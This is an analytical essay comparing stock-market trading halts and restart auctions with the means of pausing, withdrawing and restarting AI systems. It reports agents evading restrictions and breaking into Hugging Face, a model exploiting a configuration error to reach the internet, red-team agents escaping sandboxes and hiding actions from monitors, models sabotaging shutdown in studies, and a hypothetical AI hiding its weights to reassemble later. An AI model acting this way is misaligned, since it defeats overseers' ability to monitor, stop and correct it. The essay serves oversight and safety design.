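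These numbers are invented, but the reasoning matches the European argument that exchanges should halt together so that none wins business from the others. It also explains why companies may ask for rules that bind their competitors. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed coordinated checkpoints on the abilities of new models, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez notes that such proposals address how quickly companies develop AI, but not how anyone would stop a system already running. He also found no stop provision in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed later that month.

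In June 2026, while Anthropic's models were unavailable, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest. The government had to deal with the companies separately, using an export order for Anthropic and voluntary agreements with OpenAI. The campaign group ControlAI complains in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that regulators have no infrastructure for stopping several companies at once. It adds that developers have none for responding to a serious problem at a competitor, and might need hours or days to find the right people there and persuade them to act.

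### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer can withdraw a model only if it controls all the copies. Once a company has published a model's weights or had them stolen, it can stop only the copies on its own servers.

The AI Kill Switch Act asks the government to consider how developers make model weights available when it decides which systems to cover. But a developer required to keep the ability to shut down a model could not do so once thousands of people had downloaded it. An EU order to withdraw such a model could stop companies from offering it in Europe while leaving the downloaded copies in place.

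Barnett and colleagues regard limits on the open release of model weights as essential to most plans for a halt. These limits are technically easy, because a company can choose not to publish the weights, but they must be in place before publication. Afterward, governments would have to control the hardware that runs the model, perhaps even consumers' computers, which is among the least developed of the proposed measures.

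Open models would undermine a short pause less than a long one. If only a few companies' closed models have the most dangerous abilities, stopping those models makes the abilities unavailable until open models catch up. A pause of several years would give open-model developers time to do so, unless it covered them too.

### Across borders

The June order reached users worldwide because one American company controlled both models. The US government had asked the company only to exclude foreign nationals, and the worldwide withdrawal was a side effect. A country whose companies run the leading models can therefore stop much more than a country that only uses them. If the European Commission ordered an American company to withdraw a model from the EU, the company could keep offering it in the United States.

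The EU has partly solved the problem of making a stop hold across its member states. When a national authority restricts a high-risk system that breaks the rules, and the Commission finds the measure justified, every member state must restrict that system too. If the system complies with the rules but still presents a risk they failed to foresee, the Commission can only judge the national measure and propose others, so the restriction does not automatically extend to other member states.

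The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, have agreed to much less. On 25 September 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel between the two countries for AI incidents, according to a Reuters report that month. It also announced a dialogue on advanced AI, which the United States called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

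Unless the two governments add rules for joint stops, the channel will resemble the agreement between the Brazilian exchange and CME Group, under which each exchange tells the other about a halt and the other decides how to respond. That could still be valuable, since even OpenAI and Hugging Face, a customer and its supplier, were slow to connect what each of them knew in July. If an American AI system broke into Chinese computers by accident, a quick message explaining what had happened might prevent the Chinese government from treating it as an attack.

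A joint pause would be much harder, because each country would worry that the other was secretly carrying on. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) suggest that states could deter each other from building destabilising AI, without relying on trust, by threatening to sabotage the work. Barnett and colleagues include this strategy in their comparison. Such threats might discourage a country from racing ahead, but they're a poor way to coordinate a temporary stop, since sabotage during an incident could look like part of the incident.

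### Stopping the supply of chips

Some proposals avoid monitoring every computer by targeting the factories that make AI chips. Barnett and colleagues describe a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips. Advanced chip factories are few, expensive and fragile, and a rival country can watch them by satellite or measure their electricity use. Barnett and colleagues think one country might even impose the moratorium alone as a last resort.

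The October 2026 proposal that William Fithian and Wesley Holliday helped write is less strict, because factories could keep making chips that only run existing models. The advantage is that people could keep using today's AI, and use it more, while the training of more capable models stopped. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated the readiness of such chips as medium, meaning they still needed significant work.

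Neither plan could act as a circuit breaker. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, stopping chip production for a day would leave the world with about 0.3 per cent less computing power than it would otherwise have had, and stopping for a year would leave it with less than a third. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so an agent attacking another company would not slow down.

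The delay is deliberate because a plan that works over years gives governments time to check that others are complying, and an error of a few days either way does little damage. The drawback is that the plan has to begin long before the danger arrives, when the evidence for it is weakest. Barnett and colleagues also consider what to do if leaders act only after serious harm. Governments would first deal with the emergency and then set up worldwide monitoring of computing power, with chips either switched off or limited to approved work. They warn that the monitoring tools have to be built in advance.

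## Restarting after a halt, in markets and in AI

The rules that halt share trading also specify how it resumes. Most legal powers to stop AI systems do not include a restart procedure, and OpenAI paused in 2026 before it had worked out many of its own conditions for restarting.

### How trading reopens

US exchanges reopen a halted stock with an auction. Traders submit orders during the halt, and when it ends the exchange sets the price at which the most shares can trade.

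Suppose a large company's share had price bands at $19 and $21, and the price stuck at $19 until the exchange paused trading. Five minutes later the exchange holds eight orders:

| Buy orders | Sell orders |
| --- | --- |
| 400 shares at up to $19.20 | 500 shares at $18.40 or more |
| 300 at up to $19.00 | 300 at $18.80 or more |
| 500 at up to $18.80 | 400 at $19.00 or more |
| 600 at up to $18.40 | 500 at $19.50 or more |

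For each possible price, the exchange adds up how many shares buyers would take and how many sellers would sell. The smaller total is the number that can trade at that price.

| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered | Shares that would trade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $19.50 | 0 | 1,700 | 0 |
| $19.20 | 400 | 1,200 | 400 |
| $19.00 | 700 | 1,200 | 700 |
| $18.80 | 1,200 | 800 | 800 |
| $18.40 | 1,800 | 500 | 500 |

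The share reopens at $18.80. Everyone who trades in the auction gets that price, including the buyer who would have paid $19.20. The two highest bidders get all the shares they wanted, and the third gets 100 of the 500 they wanted. The third buyer's order for the remaining 400 becomes the best bid in the order book, the $19.00 sell order becomes the best ask, and ordinary trading resumes.

An auction can also produce a bad price if the buyers have not come back. On 24 August 2015, many funds reopened, moved sharply and paused again within minutes. The exchanges that list US shares have since adopted a common limit on reopening prices. In the example, the share stopped at $19, so the first auction can't reopen it below $18.05, which is 5 per cent less. Suppose the three highest bidders stay away, the fourth bids only $17.50, and one seller will take any price. The auction would clear at $17.50,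 which is below the limit, so the exchange waits another five minutes and lowers the limit by another 95 cents, to $17.10. The share then reopens at $17.50, or higher if somebody bids more in those five minutes.

In South Korea, the reopening auction starts only after a waiting period. During the halt of 15 October 2026, the exchange took no new orders for 20 minutes, though investors could cancel existing ones, according to UA.News' *Trading halted in South Korea after KOSPI fell more than 8%* (2026). A 10-minute auction followed. The KOSPI closed down 7.57 per cent, a slightly smaller fall than the one that triggers the halt.

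Two features make these restarts work. The halt ends after a set time, so no official has to declare the market safe. The auction then tests whether buyers are back, since their orders commit their own money. Reopening a share too early also does fairly little harm, because trading in it can pause again.

Stops on a single firm work differently. Nasdaq's kill switch, for example, keeps a firm from trading until it has explained and fixed the problem, however long that takes. The switch responds to a fault that won't go away by itself, and most reasons for pausing an AI system are also problems that won't go away by themselves.

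### What could replace the clock and the auction

During a 15-minute trading halt, traders can learn new information and change what they are willing to pay, but an AI model's weights are the same after a pause as before. If agents attacked another company's servers because a test rewarded it, they would probably do so again when the same test restarted. A pause alone helps only when the problem came from how fast systems reacted to each other. For example, if 400 trading agents sold because of one fake headline, someone might expose it as false during a short halt.

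*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* makes a similar distinction and puts two steps between a stop and a return to normal. Gruetzemacher's first step is to remove the threat while the containment measures are still in place, because lifting them earlier would bring back the conditions that led to the stop. After an accident, this may be as simple as disabling the mechanism agents used to coordinate. His second step is to restart systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until somebody has verified that the threat is gone. He suggests that data centres could have safe modes for this purpose, and that much of the checking should be automatic.

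An AI system that is working against people is much harder to clear for restart. Gruetzemacher imagines one that hides pieces of its weights on many people's devices, along with a small program that follows the news and reassembles the system when governments relax their restrictions. In such cases he would keep each restriction until people had verified that the danger was over. Keeping some restrictions permanently would be surest, but he doubts that anyone would choose this unless the damage had been close to threatening human survival.

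A diagnostic restart is the closest equivalent to a reopening auction, but it is a weak test for rare faults. Suppose again that a company runs a million agent tasks a day, one of which is dangerous. A trial of a million tasks would have about a 37 per cent chance of including no dangerous task. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, the trial would need about three million tasks, or three days of normal work. If the safe mode allowed only 1 per cent of normal traffic, that would take 300 days. But a fault that appears in one task in a hundred would probably show up within 300 tasks.

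These figures also depend on the model behaving in the trial as it does in real work. Models can sometimes recognise a test, and OpenAI now wants developers to track how often they do, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

### OpenAI's pauses and restarts

OpenAI tried a small version of this sequence before the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff using an internal model that could work alone for very long periods noticed unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on what staff had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. The weakness of this method is that tests based on past incidents check for known faults, and those incidents happened because of faults nobody had thought to test for.

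The pauses after Hugging Face were much larger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes three stops with different conditions for restarting.

| What stopped | What had to happen first |
| --- | --- |
| Use of frontier models in research, where the model could run code or reach the internet | Staff cleared each job separately, after restoring a more limited way to run code |
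| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks | OpenAI strengthened and attacked its own test environments, and extended its monitoring |
| The largest planned training run | Smaller runs had to supply "more evidence of alignment" |

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers adjust its weights according to its scores. Alignment here means that the model behaves as its developers intend and accepts human oversight. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, ten days after the post. In the post, OpenAI listed what it was doing before the restart but did not say what results it required, so outsiders could not judge whether ten days of extra evidence was a lot or a little.

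Some jobs stayed paused longer, until staff had moved them to better protected systems. Safety research went first, which is sensible, though it means some of the first models to run again were doing work that OpenAI needed to judge the rest.

The next pause began on 20 September, when a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, but did not announce the restart until 23 October.

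Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the training environment. According to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents used previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

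The test found a problem at first, which makes it more convincing than a test that finds nothing. OpenAI concluded only that it had found no way of reaching the internet that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. There could still be a difficult route that the monitors would miss, or an easy one that they would catch. The attacking agents were also only as capable as OpenAI's models at the time, and the training was meant to produce more capable ones.

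OpenAI restarted in a restricted mode, as Gruetzemacher recommends, but used it for full-scale training as well as diagnosis. Its models now train without internet access, on a stored copy of web material that the company calls an "offline world". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that this will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but that OpenAI did not describe the safeguards.

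Outside checking came late and was incomplete. On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

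### The safety case as a restart test

On 28 September, three days before it resumed training, OpenAI proposed a more formal condition. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier RL run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power, already use them.

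A safety case differs from a list of precautions because it has to connect the evidence to a conclusion. A simple one for a training run might claim that agents will do no harm outside the company, and support this with three further claims:

- Agents are unlikely to escape. In tests, 1 per cent of attempts succeeded.
- Monitors will notice an escape. In tests, they missed 5 per cent.
- Staff can stop the agents in time once the monitors notice. In drills, this failed 2 per cent of the time.

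With these invented figures, the chance that an attempt leads to an escape nobody stops is

0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.0007

or about one in 1,400. Writing the argument out in this way shows where it is weakest. The calculation assumes that an agent skilled enough to escape is no better than others at avoiding monitors. If every agent that escaped could also hide, the risk would be 1 in 100, about 14 times higher. The weakness that METR and Redwood found, which would have let agents hide their actions, is the type of discovery that would break such an argument.

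*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language account of the guidelines by 卜, describes how OpenAI wants to review these arguments. The documents should cover the model's training, its containment and the monitoring. A second person then writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and separately estimating the risk, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each of them can veto the run. Auditors should get enough access to check the claims. The company should also have a plan to pause every affected run immediately if somebody later finds a problem that could undermine the argument, such as a new security flaw.

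The last requirement links the conditions for restarting to the conditions for stopping, because a company that knows which claims its argument depends on also knows which discoveries should stop the run and what it has to fix before resuming.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. Aircraft makers can draw on decades of records about how metal cracks and engines fail, while the developer of a frontier model is arguing about a system that doesn't exist until training ends. The guidelines also exclude models already in use, as The Indian Express notes, so they would not govern the return of a withdrawn product.

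Neither The Tribune nor The Straits Times mentions a safety case in its report of the October restart, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met its own new standard then. By November, enforcement of the requirement was partly automatic. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that checks whether each research job still has permission to run a model. Every job that involves agents must have a link to an approved safety case. When monitors order a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails. Gruetzemacher also recommends that a broken circuit breaker leave systems disconnected.

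Control Room can check that an approved case exists, but people still have to decide whether the case is any good.

### Lifting a government's order

A report published by California's government on 16 November proposes letting state officials order an immediate halt to a model that poses an imminent threat of catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of human control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The developer could immediately ask a court to suspend the order but would have to obey it in the meantime. The state's emergency office would later investigate, draw lessons and update its guidance. The proposal needs new legislation.

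The condition for lifting the order could let a model return with the same fault. Turning the model off may end the imminent danger before anyone has found the cause, and the rule, read literally, could then require officials to withdraw the order immediately. Gruetzemacher's first step would prevent this if the law required the developer to show that it had removed the cause. The report's proposed investigation seems meant for learning afterwards, not for deciding whether the model can restart.

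Even so, a stated condition for restarting is better than none. Claude Fable 5, one of the two models Anthropic withdrew after the US government's order of 12 June, later returned. The government had no published standard for imposing or lifting such an order on an AI model.

### Who decides that it is safe

| Restart | Who judges readiness | Evidence | Who bears the cost of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
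| US share after a pause | Nobody; the clock and the auction settle it | Orders backed by money | All venues and traders together |
| OpenAI, August and September 2026 | OpenAI | Its own tests and repairs | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Senior leaders, each with a veto | A written argument and a dissent report | The company that employs the reviewers |
| California's proposal | State officials, subject to a court | Whether the imminent danger has passed | The developer and its customers |
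| The June order against Anthropic | The US government | No published standard | Anthropic and its customers |

The companies in the table judge themselves and lose money while they wait. OpenAI's August post says meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone added about a fifth to the computing needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the new requirements also slow its releases. A chief scientist with a veto must therefore weigh a possible accident against a delay that is certain.

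OpenAI has people whose job is to counter that pressure, but their powers are limited. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards before a model's release. The company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject its recommendations. The November post says that decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient "may" go to the advisory group, not that they must.

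Officials may keep a halt order in place too long because they would take the blame for a disaster after a restart but, unlike the developer, don't lose customers while a model is off. California's requirement that officials withdraw the order, enforceable in court, makes sense for that reason.

By 1 December OpenAI was asking for common standards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want every company to show that it has adequate safeguards before its models pass each agreed level of ability. At the first level, the test would mainly be whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI cited its own pause as an example of a costly decision made without knowing whether its competitors applied similar standards. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the first stage of training for its new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any security incident.

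A shared test would reduce the advantage of restarting early, as uniform halts do for exchanges, but it needs a measure that outsiders can check. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI has published its own scores, but nobody outside the company can verify them because it calculated them with internal code.

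## Where the comparison between markets and AI fails

A pause does not change an AI model, so pausing alone helps only if the problem came from how systems were reacting to each other. Markets also differ from AI in how much damage people can undo afterwards, how disruptive a stop is, how quickly problems develop and how often people get to practise. On some of these points, a nuclear reactor or a power grid is a better comparison than a stock exchange.

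### Accidents and adversaries

When share prices fall fast, each sale lowers the price and gives somebody else a reason to sell, and a halt breaks that loop. But an AI system working against its operators has a goal of its own, which a five-minute interruption does not change.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* relies on this difference. Gruetzemacher defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. In an accidental case, no system intends this. For example, agents might compete for electricity or money so fast that they exhaust the supply before people can intervene. Disconnecting the systems from each other ends the problem, so he recommends automatic breakers that are quick to reset.

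In an adversarial case, a system deliberately undermines human control and adapts to each attempt to stop it. If a circuit breaker reset quickly, the system would carry on. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends a ladder of measures, an idea from nuclear strategy. Higher officials authorise each step, and the measures stay in place until the threat is gone.

Perez describes a study of more than 100,000 trials in which some of the 13 AI models tested sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs so that they could finish a task. Telling the models to allow the shutdown did not reliably work, and most resisted more often when this instruction was in the developer's standing instructions than when it came from the user. But the researchers had designed these tests to provoke resistance. In a set of more realistic scenarios, resisting shutdown was one of the rarer kinds of misbehaviour,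 at about 16 per cent. Nobody knows how common it is in ordinary use.

The comparison with markets holds best for agents that trade, because panic selling can spread among them as it does among people. Even for these agents, the way they are stopped matters. In a simulated market, Wang and Saxena tested two responses when an agent's losses reached 3 per cent. Freezing the agent kept it from deepening the fall. Selling its holdings made prices collapse by more than half after 400 of 450 price shocks, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits. An automatic stop for other kinds of agent should likewise avoid setting off new actions, such as handing unfinished work to agents that are still running.

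### Cases that fit neither description

Gruetzemacher accepts that the two types overlap and that he has not explained how to tell them apart when an incident is first detected.

He classes "slow capture" as accidental. In slow capture, people come to depend on AI over many years and lose the skills and institutions they need to control it. No circuit breaker suits this case, because there is no sudden change to trigger it and a stop would take away systems that people could no longer do without.

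He also describes a short period after a capable system has escaped but before it has spread to other computers. Although this case is adversarial, the system may have copied itself by the time officials authorise the second rung of the ladder. An automatic stop would suit it better, provided that the stop did not also end automatically.

The break-in at Hugging Face seemed partly accidental, because the agents began cooperating in a way nobody had planned, but they also deliberately evaded restrictions. When OpenAI took their message service offline in early July, the agents lost contact for a few days, much as they would have under a quick-reset breaker, but they had a new message board within a day of the restart.

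Within one company, the cause is a poor basis for deciding whether a stop should be automatic, because people may not know it yet. It is much more useful for deciding how long the stop should last. Gruetzemacher's preference for a deliberate decision is more persuasive for a country's networks or power supply, where a mistaken stop would do so much harm.

### What people can undo

After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Nobody can undo the theft of confidential data or of a model's weights, because the thief keeps the copy.

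Market losses can't always be reversed. CME Group cancelled no share index futures trades on the day of the 2010 flash crash, and Knight Capital had to keep most of its mistaken trades in 2012. A halt doesn't undo anything by itself. Trading losses are still easier to repair than harm from AI systems, mainly because they are sums of money that somebody can repay.

Some damage by AI agents can be repaired too. A company can replace stolen passwords and restore deleted files from a backup, but stopping the agent does not do either. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. After stopping the agent, the business still has to find out whether the payment is pending or complete. If the agent was altering customer records, stopping it prevents further changes but leaves the wrong entries in place.

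The best reply is to slow down the steps that people can't undo. Reid and colleagues propose a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting market action. If a bank held every payment by an agent for ten minutes, a stop during that time would cancel the payment. A limit on outgoing data would similarly protect model weights. Copying a 500-gigabyte model takes about 67 minutes at one gigabit per second, but more than four and a half days at a hundredth of that speed.

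Delays can't help when the harm comes from information that a model has already shown to someone, and they slow down legitimate work. But where they are practical, they give AI operators something like an exchange's ability to cancel trades. Without them, an automatic stop has to rely on early signs, which are weaker evidence and cause more false alarms.

### What a stop costs

Most people who want to sell a share can wait five minutes, but someone who relies on an AI service for urgent work may not be able to wait, and may not get another chance to do the work.

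An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which has about a third of the cloud market, gives an idea of what happens when shared computing stops. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), it began in northern Virginia at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and ended at 2:20 p.m. the next day. The first fault, in a database service that many other AWS services use, lasted less than three hours, but it led to other faults, and the system that distributes traffic between machines was still producing errors that afternoon. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*, thousands of websites and apps failed or slowed down.

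Reporter.gr's *Παγκόσμια αναστάτωση από βλάβη στην AWS*, which relays reporting by CNBC, lists some effects of an AWS outage. Lloyds Banking Group confirmed problems with some of its services, and the crypto exchange Coinbase said many users could not reach it. Some United and Delta passengers said they couldn't check in or drop off their bags, and users reported problems with the UK tax authority's website.

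This outage was more disruptive than pausing one AI model would be, because it also hit databases and websites that had nothing to do with AI. But it shows that a stop of a few hours can cause trouble for much longer. The US market-wide halt avoids this partly because every exchange has a procedure for reopening.

The withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 is a closer comparison. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and its other models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. In an open letter, more than 300 security specialists asked the government to reverse the order, arguing that it took the best tools from defenders while attackers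 were improving. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. It had been public for only three days when it was withdrawn, so few customers can have built much around it. Losing a model that businesses had used for a year would be far more disruptive.

Security work is the hardest case for a general pause. Hugging Face caught the July break-in with a detection system that used language models. A pause on all AI services during the attack might have disabled that system while leaving the attackers with access to Hugging Face's servers. The Indian Express (2026) adds that hackers could seize a kill switch and use it. A trader can also trigger a market halt on purpose, but that only stops trading for a few minutes.

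Smaller firms may suffer most from a stop. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro, in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, that large companies can afford to use many models, while smaller ones are more likely to depend on the same few.

Pausing training or tests affects people outside the developer much less than pausing a deployed system does. Suppose a training run uses 100,000 chips at an invented price of $2 an hour each. Five idle minutes would cost the developer about $17,000, and 11 idle days would cost about $53 million, but no customer would lose a service.

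Stopping individual agents causes still less disruption, even when the trigger is oversensitive. In ordinary hours with no attack, Wang and Saxena's fast control halted 400 agents based on a DeepSeek model an average of 0.6 times an hour. Raising the trigger from three standard deviations to five cut this to 0.2. Agents based on a Gemini model set it off more often, 2.4 times an hour at the lower setting. Adding a loss limit also cut their trading by more than half, from 9.8 to 4.1 per cent of their holdings an hour.

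Gruetzemacher suggests ordering a stop only once the damage from an incident is roughly as large as the damage the stop would cause. He would also make stops less harmful in advance, for instance by securing supplies of food, medicine and power, so that leaders would be more willing to order one. A company can do the same on a small scale by keeping a backup method for work it can't postpone.

A pause that causes little disruption, like the five-minute trading halt for a single share, is realistic for training runs, tests and single agents, but not for a widely used AI service.

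### Minutes and weeks

The worst of the 2010 crash took four and a half minutes. At OpenAI, about eight weeks passed from when a team first saw an agent use a message board to when the company traced a break-in to its own agents. If AI incidents take weeks, people would seem to have time to decide for themselves whether to pause a system.

The time a pause provides is useful only to people who know that something is wrong. OpenAI did not know that its agents had reached Hugging Face. NDTV Profit reports that later reviews found vulnerabilities that other AI companies, including Anthropic and Meta, had also missed. An automatic stop would not have helped with problems that no monitor could detect. The comparison with markets is weak here because everyone can see a falling share price at once.

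Even people who see the danger may not act. Perez recounts that in February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee finally pressed it, and the man died ten days later. This case is extreme, but OpenAI's staff also left a test running in June after seeing its agents scan the internal network.

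Long incidents can also contain very short ones. Perez cites a study in which a monitor caught about 95 per cent of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If a step takes ten seconds, that leaves an average of 37 seconds to intervene. Markets need automatic halts mainly because prices move too fast for people. AI companies sometimes need them for the same reason, and sometimes because the people on duty hesitate or are asleep.

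### The first use

US exchanges have learned a lot from using their halts. They revised the market-wide thresholds after the first use in 1997, and after the failures of August 2015 they changed how shares reopen. The single-share rule gives them thousands more cases to learn from each year. A national stop for AI might get its first real use in the emergency it was meant for, with untested thresholds.

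The market-wide rule for shares also went unused for years, and officials judged its first halt unnecessary. That false alarm did little enough harm to be a useful lesson. An unnecessary nationwide halt to AI services would also teach people a great deal, but few governments could keep the rule in place after many such halts.

Small stops are easier to practise. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Hall that cutting off a system locally is "probably technically trivial", since somebody can unplug a cable, but that doing it worldwide would be almost impossible. A company could cut off a few agents every week and measure how long it takes, what breaks and whether the work can resume. It would then have a record like the one exchanges have from halting trading in single shares.

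Pause drills can cause problems if AI systems learn from them. Perez summarises work by Orseau and Armstrong showing that some learning systems, if interrupted repeatedly during training, learn to avoid or seek interruptions. Only some training methods prevent this. Traders also adapt to halts, which is why economists worry about the magnet effect, but they can't alter the exchange's halt system. An AI agent with enough access might tamper with its own stop control. Drills should therefore use a control the agent can't reach, and developers should keep drill data out of training.

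### Reactors and power grids

Gruetzemacher names two other precedents for automatic stops, the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor and the automatic disconnection of parts of a power grid.

A reactor shuts down when a measurement such as pressure leaves its safe range. Control rods drop into the core and absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, stopping it within seconds. On a power grid, the frequency of the current falls when demand exceeds supply. Automatic equipment then disconnects some customers so the rest keep power.

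| | Share trading | Reactor | Power grid | AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What keeps the danger going | Traders reacting to each other | A physical reaction | Demand greater than supply | Agents reacting to each other, or one system's behaviour |
| Who or what can work around the stop | Traders, by selling early or elsewhere | Nothing in the core | Nothing on the grid | Possibly the system itself |
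| What remains after the stop | Unfilled orders | Hot fuel that needs cooling | Customers without power | Unfinished tasks, and any copies or stolen data |

A nuclear reactor is a better model than a market when the cause is a fault in one system. Operators keep a reactor off until they know why it shut down, because they don't expect the problem to pass if they wait five minutes. They also set the shutdown limits well short of the point where fuel melts, because that damage is permanent. An AI developer that stopped a training run at the first forbidden internet connection would be following the same logic.

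A system may also need further work after it stops. A reactor's fuel, for example, keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami then disabled their cooling and three cores melted. Perez makes a similar point about chemical plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order.

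Some AI agents also need to be stopped with care. If an agent is moving a company's records from one database to another, stopping it halfway may leave both databases incomplete. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that an AI kill switch should be a set of actions that can "stop, isolate, and safely degrade" a system. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can come to a halt "in a safe state", but Perez notes that it does not define a safe state.

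The power grid is the best model for the harm that stopping can cause. Its operators decide beforehand which customers to disconnect first, and usually try to spare hospitals. Tomašev and colleagues propose something similar for markets of AI agents. The first responses would be to raise transaction costs or limit the requests that unusually fast agents can make, and the last would be to pause everything except essential activity. The list of exceptions is the weak point, because an attacker who knew that a hospital's account would keep running would have a good reason to steal it.

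Neither engineering example shows how to stop an adversary. As Perez puts it, a chemical reaction resists stopping only through thermodynamics, while a capable agent can study the stopping mechanism and try to defeat it. Markets are more instructive because traders know the halt rule and adapt to it. There is evidence that some traders sell early or move to another venue, which is a mild example of what an AI system might do, although no trader has yet tried to disable an exchange's halt messages.

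### Limits set beforehand

Some people think those looking for an AI circuit breaker have drawn the wrong lesson from finance. In *Useful Is Not Governable*, the blogger meelod uses Knight Capital's failure to argue that fast automated systems need operational controls in place before anything goes wrong. An AI agent's permissions could work like a broker's pre-trade checks, with separate rules for what it may propose, prepare, carry out with approval and never do. For example, an agent that compares suppliers would not be allowed to sign a contract.

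The essay's other reason is that agents change. A trading program does a narrow job, but an AI agent's behaviour can shift when its developer updates the model or somebody connects a new tool. Assistants also gain powers gradually, as one employee adds a database and another automates the last manual step, and each change looks like an improvement. A circuit breaker set for the original assistant would then be applied to a different system, just as Citigroup's price control was still at its pandemic setting two years later.

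Wang and Saxena's simulation supports setting limits beforehand. One control made agents seek corroboration of a headline before acting on it. When this check missed half of 400 agents, the fake headline still crashed the market in 88 per cent of runs. When the agents also had the fast control and hard loss limits, no run crashed, even though the check still missed half. The limits worked because they did not depend on anyone recognising that the headline was false.

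Limits fail too, as Knight's unenforced account limit and OpenAI's supposedly closed test environment showed. According to Gulf News, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises both giving agents access only to what their task requires and being ready to cut their network access and their connection to the machines that run the model. NDTV Profit reports that Surya Ganguli of Stanford University prefers layers of monitoring and barriers, including automated tripwires, to a single button.

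Operational controls and circuit breakers overlap more than the argument suggests. A loss limit that a firm sets in advance to freeze a trading agent is both an operational control and a circuit breaker for that agent. The case against literal breakers is strongest for a single threshold meant to stop every AI system at once, where the market comparison is also weakest.
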